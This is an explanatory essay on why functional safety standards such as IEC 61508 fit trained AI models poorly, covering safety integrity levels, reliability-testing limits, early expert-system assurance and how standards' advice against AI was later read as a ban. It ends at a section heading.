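# Why safety standards fit AI systems poorly, and why safety engineers and AI researchers use different words

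## What safety standards ask for, and how a trained model differs from written software

Safety standards are published documents that set out how to develop equipment whose failure could injure people, such as railway signals, car brakes and the emergency shut-down systems of chemical plants. Standards committees extended them to software over several decades, assuming that people would specify, write and inspect it line by line. Developers now build most artificial intelligence (AI) by fitting a model to large amounts of data, and the fitting largely determines how the model behaves. Anyone who wants such a model to operate a car's brakes has to satisfy standards based on the earlier assumption.

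Safety practitioners and AI researchers also come from separate traditions. The practitioners are engineers, assessors and regulators who work on aircraft, railways, process plants, vehicles and medical devices, while the researchers develop or study AI models. Both groups use the words "safety", "risk" and "validation", but they often mean different things by them. To follow their disagreements, a reader needs to know something about what a safety standard requires and how a trained model comes to behave as it does.

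### Harm, risk and failure

The usual starting point is IEC 61508, a general safety standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It was first published in the late 1990s, with a second edition in 2010. In principle it covers any electrical, electronic or programmable system on which safety depends. IEC (2022) includes gas burner controls, crane load indicators, railway signalling and medical devices among its examples.

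There are few core terms, and IEC (2003) repeats most of them in IEC 61511, the related standard for refineries, chemical plants and other process industries. Harm is physical injury or damage to people's health, whether directly or through damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. Tolerable risk is the risk people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk.

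Society sets the threshold for safety in this sense. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, points out that on a literal reading German roads were safe, because Germans went on driving even though more than 5,000 people a year were dying on the roads at the time. Ladkin leaves readers to judge whether that makes sense, and adds that anyone who works to IEC 61508 has to work with it.

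The standard deals only with functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a system responding correctly to its inputs. At a level crossing, a barrier that stays up as a train approaches is a functional safety problem. Lead in the barrier's paint may poison somebody, but the standard doesn't cover it.

When engineers find a hazard, their best option is often to design it away, for instance by building a bridge over the railway. *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004), a basic guide to the standard, gives such measures primary importance. Where the hazard remains, engineers add a safety function, which is meant to bring the equipment to a safe state or keep it there. They must specify what each safety function has to do and how likely it must be to do it. In an example from IEC's overview, valve Y should open in 2 seconds when the pressure rises to 2.6 bar, to prevent pressure vessel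 X from rupturing, and the function should cut the risk by a factor of 150.

Safety functions can fail, and the standard classifies their failures by cause. Random hardware failures happen when parts degrade. Engineers can predict their rate across many components, but not when the next one will happen. Systematic failures result from mistakes in the specification, design, code or operating procedures, and they recur whenever the triggering conditions do. Replacing a part with an identical one does not fix them, so someone has to change the design or the procedure. Software failures are systematic because software does not wear out.

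According to IEC's overview, designers in the 1970s concentrated on random hardware failures, but complex systems later required much more attention to systematic ones. The overview cites a study by the Health and Safety Executive, the British workplace safety regulator, of 34 control system incidents in chemical plants and machinery. The primary cause was the specification in 44% of cases, design and implementation in 15%, and changes after commissioning in 20%. The sample is small, but the figures help explain why safety practitioners care so much about getting the specification right.

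### Safety integrity levels

Four safety integrity levels (SILs) grade how reliable a safety function must be, with SIL 4 the most demanding. Reliability is measured on one of two scales, depending on how often the function is needed. For functions that wait for an emergency, such as the valve above, the measure is the probability that the function fails when needed. For functions that act continuously, or are needed more than about once a year, it is the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

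| Level | Probability of dangerous failure per demand | Equivalent risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 times | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

To choose a level, engineers compare the risk without the safety function to the tolerable risk. Suppose a machine would kill one person every 10 years without the function, and the tolerable frequency is one death every 800 years. The function must then reduce the risk by a factor of 80, which puts it in SIL 1. The valve must reduce risk by a factor of 150, so it needs SIL 2.

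A higher level is not always better. Ladkin gives the example of the "dead man's handle" on British trains, which applies the brakes if the driver lets go. Drivers collapse so rarely that the device acts less than once a year across the whole system. At SIL 4 it would fail about once in 10,000 years, which Ladkin considers needlessly strict when SIL 2 or SIL 3 would do.

For hardware, the arithmetic is fairly direct. Engineers look up how often sensors or relays of a given type fail, combine the rates and compare the result with the band. Software has no wear-out rates to look up, and IEC acknowledges in a note to its tables that many systematic causes can only be assessed qualitatively. Testing does not solve this either. The upper limit for SIL 3 on the hourly scale is one dangerous failure in ten million hours, or about 1,140 years of running time. Ladkin cites two 1993 analyses, one by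 Littlewood and Strigini and one by Butler and Finelli, which found that statistical testing could not feasibly establish software failure rates below 10⁻⁵ per hour, the loosest limit in the last column of the table.

The level also determines how developers must work. The 61508 Association (2023), an industry body, publishes a 45-item checklist for assessing software against the standard, which grades development methods by rigour. SIL 1 and SIL 2 require the lowest grade, SIL 3 the next, and SIL 4 the highest. At SIL 3, for example, an assessor looks for specification tools or semi-formal methods, such as state diagrams with exact rules. At SIL 4, developers must specify the safety function with a formal method, meaning a mathematical notation that permits proof.

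The reasoning, which is plausible, is that careful work leaves fewer mistakes. But Ladkin objects that nobody had shown a link between a specific technique and a specific level of software quality, let alone across all four SILs. If Ladkin is right, the label "SIL 3 software" gives a buyer more information about how people developed a program than about how often it will fail.

### The V-shaped process and traceability

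Safety practitioners usually draw software development as a V. The left arm runs down from requirements through design to code, and the right arm climbs back up through tests of larger and larger pieces of the software. *Safety-related application software for machinery*, a guide from the German accident insurers (DGUV), calls this structured process the essential requirement of the machinery standards.

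1. **Requirement.** The team derives a software requirement from the system requirement. It might read: "The program shall command valve Y to open within 0.1 seconds of a pressure reading of 2.6 bar or more." The requirement gets its own identifier, and reviewers check that it is precise and unambiguous.
2. **Design.** The team divides the program into modules, perhaps one to read the sensor, one to compare the reading with the limit and one to drive the valve. It also designs the program's checks on itself, and keeps the safety-related parts as simple as it can.
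3. **Code.** Programmers write each module, often in a restricted subset of a language such as C that leaves out error-prone features. Other people review what they write.
4. **Unit test.** Testers run each module alone. They might give the comparison module readings of 2.59, 2.60 and 2.61 bar and check that the answer changes at the right place.
5. **Integration test.** The team joins the modules together, loads them onto the real hardware and tests the combination.
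6. **Validation.** Engineers test the finished system against its original safety requirements. Here they raise the pressure and time the valve.

Each test on the right arm corresponds to a stage on the left. Unit tests check the module design, integration tests check the overall structure, and validation checks the software against the requirements. The team plans the validation early, and its plan must list the input signals, with their sequences and values, and the expected outputs. Verification means checking that each step's output meets the objectives set for it.

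Traceability connects the stages of the V. An assessor who uses the 61508 Association's checklist must find evidence that every software safety requirement has a unique identity and a link to the system requirement behind it. Further links connect the software requirement to the design and the tests. Someone can start from the hazard of a bursting vessel and find the line of code that contains the number 2.6, or start from that line and find out why it exists. If the plant's owners later lower the limit to 2.4 bar, the links show which modules to change and which tests to repeat. The developers must also keep every version of the code, documents and tools under control, so that they can rebuild an earlier release.

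Engineers on real projects return to earlier stages of the V as they work. Ladkin criticises the standard for showing hazard analysis as a single early stage, when engineers need to repeat it as the design takes shape. In Ladkin's level-crossing example, they can see from the outset that the barrier might stay up when a train comes. They can ask what happens if something cuts the cable between the train sensors and the processor only once the design calls for that cable. Once programmers have written code, engineers must also consider whether the compiler, the tool that turns source code into machine instructions, might change the code's meaning.

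### Safety cases and sector standards

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The many documents that this process produces do not by themselves show that the system is safe. For the pressure vessel, the top claim might be that the risk of rupture is tolerable at this plant. Two claims would support it: that the hazard analysis found the credible causes of excess pressure, and that the valve meets SIL 2. Test results, failure data and review records would support those claims. Because the reasoning is explicit, a regulator who thinks the hazard analysis missed a blocked pipe can say which claim fails.

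British law requires companies to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". Ladkin explains that the Health and Safety Executive often uses IEC 61508 to judge whether a company has done so.

One of the aims of IEC 61508, as IEC (2010) states in its description of Part 1, is to help committees write standards for particular products and sectors. Some sector standards derive from it, while aviation developed its own. The main ones are these:

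- **ISO 26262** covers road vehicles and has its own levels, ASIL A to D, which depend on how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it.
- **DO-178C** covers software in aircraft and sets the rigour of development by how serious a failure would be for the flight.
- **EN 50128**, and since 2023 its successor EN 50716, covers railway software.
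- **IEC 61511** covers safety systems in the process industries.

### How engineers train a model

Nobody has managed to write a rule that identifies pedestrians in camera images as exactly as "2.6 bar or more" identifies dangerous pressure, because people vary in size, clothing and posture, and can be half hidden behind parked cars. Engineers therefore train a model to identify them.

They begin with data, perhaps a million images of roads in which people have marked every pedestrian. They also choose a neural network, which is a long mathematical formula made up mostly of multiplications and additions. It has millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. For each region of an image, the network returns a number *p* between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that a pedestrian is there. The parameters start at random values, so the first estimates are worthless.

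The next ingredient is a loss function, a formula that scores how wrong an estimate is. A common choice is −ln *p* where there is a pedestrian and −ln(1 − *p*) where there is none. If a pedestrian is present and the network returns 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. If it returns 0.1, the loss is 2.3. The training program averages the loss *L* over a batch of images and calculates, for every parameter θ, how *L* would change if θ rose slightly. It then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

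θ_new = θ_old − η × ∂L/∂θ

Here η is the step size, which the engineers choose. The program repeats the adjustment many thousands of times, and the estimates gradually improve.

A network with millions of parameters can do well on its training images partly by memorising them. Engineers therefore hold back some of the marked images as a test set and test the finished model on them. If it finds 970 of the 1,000 pedestrians in the test set, they can estimate that it will find about 97% of pedestrians in other images of the same kind.

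Engineers select the images, write instructions for the people who mark them, and choose the network, the loss function and the length of training, but they do not decide the rule that the model ends up applying. A reviewer of the valve program can point to the line that contains 2.6. But the detector's files hold a modest amount of ordinary code and millions of numbers that no person chose, and none of those numbers on its own describes what a pedestrian looks like.

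### A pedestrian detector as a safety function

Consider a car with a camera behind the windscreen. A trained model examines each image and reports where it finds pedestrians. A conventional program, which people wrote line by line, works out whether the car is about to hit one of them and, if so, applies the brakes. The hazard is a moving car with a person in its path, and emergency braking is the safety function. Following the pattern of the valve, a safety engineer might write this requirement:

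> **PED-1.** When the car is travelling at 50 km/h or less in daylight on a dry road, and a pedestrian is in its path no more than 25 metres ahead, the emergency braking system shall apply full braking within 0.5 seconds. This function shall meet safety integrity level 2 (SIL 2), with fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 demands.

The figures are illustrative but consistent. At 50 km/h a car covers about 7 metres in half a second and needs roughly 12 more to stop with firm braking, 19 in total, so a car that starts 25 metres from the pedestrian stops about 6 metres short. The per-demand scale applies if a driver meets such an emergency less than once a year. A carmaker would use an ASIL from ISO 26262 instead of the SIL.

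The engineer would next divide PED-1 among the parts of the system. The camera might get 0.05 seconds to deliver an image, the model 0.15 seconds to report the pedestrian, and the braking program and the brakes the remaining 0.3. Braking for a shadow is also dangerous, because the car behind may not stop in time, so false alarms need their own requirement. The engineers must balance the two requirements when they choose how high *p* has to be before the system brakes. With a lower threshold, the system detects more pedestrians but also makes more emergency stops when nobody is there.

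## How safety engineering and artificial intelligence grew up apart, 1950 to 1995

PED-1 sets a limit on dangerous failures and, through its SIL, specifies how rigorous the development work must be. The pedestrian detector, by contrast, comes with a score on a test set. Safety engineers and AI researchers settled on these different ways of judging a system over the same few decades, while serving different customers and worrying about different failures.

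### Missiles, reactors and chemical plants

Around 1950 the American armed forces began to buy systems that could not be improved by trial and error, because a single failure could do too much damage. A missile full of liquid fuel could destroy its silo on the first test. Nuclear reactors and large chemical plants raised the same problem in civilian life, where an accident could harm people outside the plant as well as those working in it. Before building such a system, engineers needed to find out how it could fail, and the methods they devised are still in use. The pressure vessel and valve Y can illustrate these methods.

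In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which the US military set out in a 1949 procedure, engineers start with a system's components and list the ways each can fail and what would follow. For a pressure sensor that controls a relief valve, they might write "reads too low" and note that the valve would stay shut while the pressure rose.

Chemical engineers at the British company ICI developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in the 1960s. A team goes through the plant drawings pipe by pipe and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to each flow, pressure and temperature. For "more pressure" in a feed pipe, the team asks what could cause it and may identify a possible blockage that nobody had thought of. The method spread after 1974, when an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people.

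H. A. Watson devised fault tree analysis at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the early 1960s to study how the Minuteman missile might launch by mistake. The analyst writes the accident at the top of the page and works down through the events that could cause it, joining them with AND and OR. For example, a pressure vessel ruptures if the pressure rises too far AND the safety function fails. The safety function fails if the sensor reads low OR the valve sticks OR the program goes wrong. If the events are rare and independent, the analyst can multiply the probabilities of events joined by AND and, as an approximation, add those of events joined by OR.

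Suppose the sensor fails in 2 of every 1,000 emergencies and the valve sticks in 3. The function has to cut the risk by a factor of 150, so it may fail in at most 6.7 of every 1,000 emergencies. That leaves about 1.7 for failures of the program. The sensor and valve figures come from records of similar parts, but a newly written program has no such records.

That gap began to matter in the 1980s, when computers replaced relays and mechanical interlocks. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, relied on software where earlier models had hardware interlocks. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died. *Software System Safety* (Uber, 1988) reviewed past software failures for NASA and found that proven methods for designing, analysing and measuring software safety did not yet exist. *The Design and Validation of Software Used in Control Systems* (Brazendale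 and Lloyd) described a plan by Britain's Health and Safety Executive to introduce safety integrity levels for software, and invited engineers in the process industries to comment on it.

### Demonstrations and test scores

John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, and a summer research project at Dartmouth College made it better known the following year. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) describes the original idea as mimicking human capabilities by computation. Much of the early success came from symbolic AI, in which people write down facts and rules and a program reasons with them. Newell, Shaw and Simon published one such program, the General Problem Solver, in 1959. Neural networks, which include the pedestrian detector, also date from these decades but attracted less attention until the 1980s.

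An AI researcher who wanted to convince colleagues would build a program and show it doing something no program had done before. One proof was good evidence that a machine could prove a theorem at all. Colleagues could learn very little from it about how often the program failed, but nobody's life depended on the failure rate.

Some evaluations were much more careful. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that used several hundred rules to recommend antibiotics. In a trial published in 1979, eight specialists graded treatments for ten meningitis patients without knowing the source of each treatment. They judged MYCIN's treatments acceptable 65% of the time, while the scores of five Stanford faculty members ranged from 42.5% to 62.5%. A safety assessor would still want to know about the other 35%, especially whether any of those treatments could have killed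 a patient.

From the late 1980s, groups increasingly tested their programs on shared collections of speech, text or images and ranked them by error rate. Shared tests made it harder to pass off a lucky demonstration as progress. But an error rate is an average over the collection, so a harmless mistake counts as much as a fatal one.

The US Department of Defense funded both missile safety and much of American AI research, but the two fields otherwise worked in quite different circumstances. Airlines and chemical companies expected to use their equipment for decades and answered to regulators. A serious accident led to an inquiry, and committees then worked the lessons into standards that might stay in force for ten years. AI researchers answered mainly to funding agencies and to each other. When their programs disappointed, they lost funding. The British government, for example, cut its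 support after the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report in 1973. AI researchers published quickly, mostly at conferences that rewarded new ideas, while safety engineers tended to be suspicious of new designs.

### How long it takes to prove a failure rate

Safety practitioners had numbers for everything else in the fault tree, but for software they mostly gave up on measuring performance and judged the development process instead. The two 1993 papers that Ladkin cites set out the arithmetic behind this choice.

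Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that software can have a failure rate even though it does not wear out. The program stays the same, but its inputs vary partly at random, so a flaw that only certain inputs trigger will cause failures at irregular intervals, much as a failing part does.

Let *p* now stand for the program's failure rate per hour, and suppose that it is constant. The probability of running for *T* hours without a failure is then e^(−pT). Testers who want to claim that the true rate is below *p* have to rule out the possibility that the program is worse and they were merely lucky. For 95% confidence, the chance of such luck must be no more than 5%:

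e^(−pT) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ (ln 20)/p ≈ 3/p

A common target for failures that could bring down an airliner is one in a billion per hour, or 10⁻⁹. To show by testing that a system meets this target, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous operation. The same rule applies when failures are counted per demand, meaning each time the system is called on to act, instead of per hour.

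| Claim, with 95% confidence | Testing needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| Below 1 failure in 100 demands (PED-1) | about 300 demands |
| Below 10⁻⁵ per hour (upper limit of SIL 1) | 34 years |
| Below 10⁻⁷ per hour (upper limit of SIL 3) | 3,400 years |
| Below 10⁻⁹ per hour (airliner) | 340,000 years |

Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers should expect to wait for the first failure of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The wait would average 1.14 million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Butler and Finelli thought budgets would rarely cover more than ten copies.

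These figures assume favourable conditions, in which the test inputs resemble those of real use, someone notices every failure, and the failure rate stays the same. They also assume that nobody changes the program, because testers cannot simply count the hours from before a change. A single failure during the test increases the required time.

One way engineers had hoped to get round the problem was to fix each bug as it appeared, plot how fast the failure rate fell and extend the line. Butler and Finelli tried this on six experimental programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Even if the line stayed straight, finding the last bug that kept each program from meeting the airliner target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

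Engineers also hoped to have separate teams write three versions of a program and take the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two of them will fail together about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs, and far more of the failures coincided than independence would predict. Testing also can't establish independence when the required failure rates are very low. If joint failures occur once in ten million hours, a team could test for 100 years and probably not see one.

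Testing faster than real time helps when a program receives inputs rarely. By Butler and Finelli's figures, a program that receives one input a month and can process a test input in a tenth of a second needs only 16 days of testing. Flight control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing it this way saves little time.

The other paper of 1993 was by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, who used Bayesian statistics, in which a probability expresses how strongly someone believes something and changes as evidence arrives. For an observer who starts with no opinion about a program that has run for *t₀* hours without failing, the probability that it will survive another *t* hours is

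t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, an observer with no other evidence should give it an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To expect a billion hours without failure, the observer would need to have watched a billion, unless there was a strong reason for confidence beforehand. A good development process might provide that reason, but Littlewood and Strigini applied a similar argument to development processes. If a method has produced ten systems and all met their target, an observer with no other evidence should put the chance that the next will do so at 11 in 12, which is far below the certainty an airliner needs.

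### Judging the process instead

Butler and Finelli saw two options, which were to accept a less demanding target or to stop trying to establish the figure by experiment. They wrote that "neither option is very appealing", and regulators used both. British nuclear guidance of the time did not allow designers to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A test team could support that figure with about 30,000 test demands without a failure, but the plant then needed a separate protection system to make up the difference. Civil aviation kept the one-in-a-billion target for the aircraft's equipment but set no numerical target for software errors. Developers instead had to follow a prescribed process, which became DO-178B.

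Not everyone accepted this. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall that eighteen years earlier they had paraphrased the aviation position, some said caricatured it, as requiring a very low failure probability and then certifying by a method that cannot show it. In 2011 they still found little hard evidence that the recommended practices worked, and no agreement on what a buyer may conclude when a developer has followed the ones for a given safety integrity level (SIL). They also complained that others had used their argument to defend the status quo.

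They also denied ever proposing a fixed limit to what testing can show. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. Faster computers have since made it possible to simulate very long tests, and the main doubt may then be whether the simulator and the check on the answers are right. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validation at SIL 4, while recognising how difficult it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way.

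The process approach has a good record in aviation. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) states that no accident to a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that the software met its safety requirements. The accidents came from requirements that were wrong or incomplete. This record is encouraging, but it cannot show which of the many prescribed practices were responsible for it, or whether they would work as well on other kinds of software.

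The arithmetic also applies to a trained model. If the pedestrian detector got all 1,000 test images right, its developers could claim with 95% confidence that it errs on fewer than 3 in 1,000 similar images. If it examined ten images a second and any error were dangerous, they would have to test it on about a trillion images without an error to show that it met the upper limit of SIL 3. In a real braking system, a single error is less likely to be dangerous because the next image usually shows the same pedestrian and gives the detector another chance, but for the same reason successive images are not independent tests.

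By comparison, PED-1's limit of one failure in 100 is practical to test, since 300 realistic emergencies without a failure would support it. Much stricter limits require other evidence in addition to a test score. Developers of conventional software could offer their specifications, reviews and traceable code as evidence, and by the late 1980s some engineers were asking what AI developers could offer.

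### Early safety work on expert systems

The AI they had in mind was the expert system, a program like MYCIN that applies rules obtained from human specialists. Industry was keen on these systems. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) described nuclear control rooms in which new displays and alarms were overloading operators with detail, and saw software that would set priorities as the logical next step.

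*Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software* (Rushby, 1988), written for NASA, was the most thorough of the early studies. NASA was interested in "intelligent cockpit aids" that could, for example, diagnose faults in flight. Rushby's main concern was that expert systems generally had no written requirements. Their builders added rules until the system seemed to work. Without a statement of the correct answer, nobody could say whether a given answer was a failure, and mechanics might discover a wrong diagnosis only when they took the engine apart. Very similar inputs could also produce wildly different outputs, which made it risky to generalise from test cases.

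Rushby cites an earlier paper in which Green and Keyes described a vicious circle. Customers did not demand verification and validation of expert systems because no one knew how to do it. No one knew how because no one had tried, and no one had tried because customers did not demand it.

Rushby proposed splitting the requirements. Developers could specify input formats, speed and similar requirements as exactly as for any other program. A requirement such as "as good as a factory expert" would have to stay vague, but developers could often state precisely how badly the system was allowed to perform. For example, one expert system planned how to load army equipment onto transport aircraft, from which crews might drop it by parachute. Although nobody could define the best possible plan, a separate conventional program could check that the aircraft's centre of gravity stayed within limits at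 every stage of unloading.

Rushby suggested testing expert systems for fault diagnosis by injecting faults into a mathematical model of the machine, passing the symptoms to the system and comparing its diagnosis with the injected fault. This would measure the system's success rate without relying on expert opinion.

For critical uses, Rushby nevertheless advised developers in the report to abandon rule-based systems that had no model of cause and effect behind their rules. He also advised that software with the most stringent requirements should behave least like AI. He was wary of the idea that a human operator would catch the errors, and mentioned folklore that people either rely completely on an expert system's advice or ignore it. Rushby and Whitehurst (1989) later developed a formal definition of consistency for expert systems.

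Ladkin later took a more favourable view, that standard verification and validation can mostly handle software based on symbolic AI but not software based on machine learning. The two views are compatible because an assessor could read an expert system's rules one by one, which is impossible with a neural network's parameters, and still have no specification to compare the rules with.

The nuclear industry made the most sustained effort. In 1988 a conference paper, *NRC (Nuclear Regulatory Commission) perspective of software QA (quality assurance)*, said only that the American regulator's future work "may address" expert systems and AI. The catalogue entry for *Expert system verification and validation for nuclear power industry applications* lists related reports from 1987 and 1988, and a set of guidelines for both expert systems and conventional software that had reached its eighth volume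 by 1995. Researchers also tried a procedure for choosing test scenarios, using two expert systems from the industry. It worked well as long as an experienced nuclear engineer made the final selection.

Elsewhere the work was more scattered. In medicine, John Fox's team developed PROforma, a formal language for describing clinical decisions, and MIRI's *John Fox on AI safety* (2014) introduces Fox as the author of a book on AI in hazardous applications. French, Culbert and Hamilton, in *Experiences in Improving the State of the Practice in Verification and Validation*, wrote from NASA and IBM that knowledge-based systems, the broader class that includes expert systems, were already in general use and that the need to assess them was becoming critical. Zerkani and Baker (1994), in *Artificial Intelligence In Safety Engineering*, looked at the reverse possibility, using AI as a tool for safety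 engineers. M. G. Rodd put the underlying question in the title of a 1995 paper, *Safe AI: is this possible?*

So the fields were always connected, but only weakly. The links depended on a few people and institutions. NASA's Langley Research Center commissioned Rushby's report on AI and employed Butler and Finelli, and Rushby commented on a draft of Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper. Organisations that already had a safety problem, such as NASA and those in the nuclear industry, initiated much of the work. It mostly concerned expert systems, whose rules people had written and could read.

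It did not give its authors a lasting place in AI research. Bloomfield had also written about licensing "intelligent software" for a nuclear conference in 1988. When Bloomfield and Rushby spoke at a conference on AI safety in 2024, they introduced themselves as outsiders.

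## How standards came to advise against artificial intelligence, 1996 to 2011

In the mid-1990s, standards committees had to decide what to recommend about AI, by which they mostly meant expert systems. IEC 61508, the general standard from which many others derive, covers AI in one row of a table and about half a page of description. Safety practitioners later cited that row as a reason to keep AI out of safety systems, although its wording is much narrower than that.

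### The clauses

The American process industries' 1996 standard, ISA 84, had an early clause against using AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Safety Systems is Coming*, an article by the process safety consultancy Kenexis, reports that the standard specifically excluded AI as a technique for achieving functional safety.

IEC 61508 followed in 1998. Part 3, which covers software, has annexes that rate development techniques for each safety integrity level (SIL). A late draft, IEC (1997), lists "Artificial intelligence - fault correction", with no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1 and a rating of "not recommended" (NR) at SILs 2 to 4. The second edition of 2010 kept these ratings, according to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices.

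IEC defines NR as "positively not recommended for this safety integrity level". Developers may still use an NR technique, but they should set out their reasons during safety planning and agree them with the assessor. Developers who leave out a "highly recommended" (HR) technique should also give reasons and get the assessor's agreement.

The table below compares the AI entry with three others from the same draft. The last two rows are ratings of programming languages from part 7 of the standard, IEC (2000), which describes the techniques. R means "recommended", and a dash means no recommendation for or against.

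| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault detection and diagnosis | – | R | HR | HR |
| Safety bag (an independent monitor) | – | R | R | R |
| Artificial intelligence, fault correction | – | NR | NR | NR |
| Dynamic reconfiguration | – | NR | NR | NR |
| C, unrestricted | R | – | NR | NR |
| C with a subset, a coding standard and static analysis tools | HR | HR | HR | HR |

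The language C has the same rating as AI at the two highest levels. Few engineers would call this a ban on C, because the next row rates it as highly recommended if programmers keep to a safe subset, follow a coding standard and use tools that check the code without running it. The committee advised against AI without adding a similar row for a restricted form that would be acceptable.

Kenexis quotes a requirement in IEC 61511, the standard for the process industries, that "the system does not use artificial intelligence or dynamic reconfiguration". It applies when a plant configures a general-purpose controller for safety use. Dynamic reconfiguration means moving software onto whatever hardware still works after a fault. It directly follows AI in the IEC 61508 table, so the pair in IEC 61511 may well come from there. Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* discusses the rules for controllers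 without a safety certificate, which call for watchdog timers, redundant inputs and an analysis of failure modes, with eleven further requirements at SIL 2. The AI condition probably belongs with these rules. If so, it restricts what a plant may do with an ordinary controller and does not cover equipment certified for safety.

The railway standard EN 50128, published in 2001 and revised in 2011, has the same fault correction entry but rates it more strictly. It advises against the technique at SIL 1 as well, and only software below that level has no recommendation.

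Other committees left AI out. Analog Devices' blogger found no mention of it in ISO 26262, the 2011 road vehicle standard, and concluded that carmakers should in theory fall back on IEC 61508. DO-178C, the aviation software standard completed in the same year, has no clause on AI either. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (Sovrano and Masetti, 2022) lists DO-178C and the nuclear standard IEC 60880 among the standards that ban AI at high levels, but quotes no clause from either. The obstacles to using AI in aircraft software come from general requirements such as traceability.

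### What "fault correction" meant

Suppose the sensor on the pressure vessel reads 0.4 bar while the temperature and inflow are rising. An expert system might have a rule that this combination is impossible. It could then treat the sensor as failed, estimate the true pressure at 2.7 bar, and pass that figure to the program that opens valve Y. The valve opens in time if the estimate is right, but if it is too low, the valve stays shut because of a figure that no instrument measured. A more conventional design would reject the reading and bring the plant to a safe state.

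The committee seems to have had this kind of correction in mind. The entry is in a table on software architecture, among measures for coping with faults while a program is running, such as restarting from an earlier state or dropping less important functions. In part 7, IEC explains that AI could support "fault forecasting", fault correction, maintenance and supervisory actions "in a very efficient way", because developers might derive the system's rules directly from the specification and check them against it. IEC cites two works, a 1986 conference paper on automatic programming and a 1989 textbook on expert systems.

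The clause, numbered C.3.12 in 2000, became C.3.9 in the 2010 edition. It is favourable until its closing note, which refers readers to the negative ratings in part 3 and to a warning that safety-related systems should normally discard faulty data rather than correct it, because only some errors can be corrected properly. The clause gives no other reason for the ratings.

The same committee recommended another technique with roots in AI, the safety bag. This is a separate computer, with its own specification, that watches the main computer and steps in if an action would be unsafe. It can be simpler than the main computer because it does not need to work out the best action. IEC cites only one work for the technique, a conference paper on using AI techniques to improve software safety. A 1991 paper by Klein describes a safety bag in Elektra, an Austrian railway interlocking system that prevents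 signallers from setting conflicting routes. A conventional program worked out the commands for signals and points, and an expert system checked them against the railway's safety rules. The expert system was therefore part of a safety function, in a role the standard recommends from SIL 2 upwards.

The pedestrian detector from PED-1 does not correct faults in this sense. It performs part of the safety function itself, so the AI entry, read literally, does not apply to it. According to a note to another table in IEC's draft, a technique missing from the table is not excluded, but it should still conform to the standard. The developers would therefore have no specific advice against their detector, but they would still have to meet every general requirement on specification, review and testing.

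### How the advice became a ban

Later writers often described the NR rating as a prohibition. Lundteigen's chapter for a Norwegian university course, also called *Functional safety and IEC 61508*, states that the 2010 edition "does not permit" AI. Earlier in the chapter, Lundteigen explains that developers may use a technique rated NR if they justify it. Sovrano and Masetti report the rating accurately, as advice against AI at SIL 2 and above, but they also write that the standard "practically forbid[s]" AI in many critical infrastructures.

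The word "practically" may be fair. A manufacturer needs an assessor's agreement to use the exception, and an assessor who has never seen a successful argument for AI has little reason to accept the first one. The manufacturer would have to pay for that argument without knowing whether it would succeed. But this is a claim about how companies and assessors behave, and Sovrano and Masetti give no count of projects that assessors rejected or companies abandoned.

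The scope of the advice widened too. Ladkin (2010), in *Software-Richtlinien für IEC 61508*, criticises some technique labels in part 3 as too general and others as too specific. "Formal methods", for example, covers hundreds of methods, while "reliability block diagrams" refers to a single calculation. The AI entry has both faults, since it joins the name of an entire field to one narrow use. A reader who remembers only the first half of the label will take it as advice about all AI.

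The railway committee made the broad reading official in 2023, when EN 50716 replaced EN 50128. The new standard's entry covers "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning". *Railway Applications*, a document on the standard's planned amendment, proposes a reminder that the table mainly concerns the architecture of safety-related functions and does not strictly apply to support tools. The working group evidently expected some readers to apply the table more widely.

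### The reasons for caution

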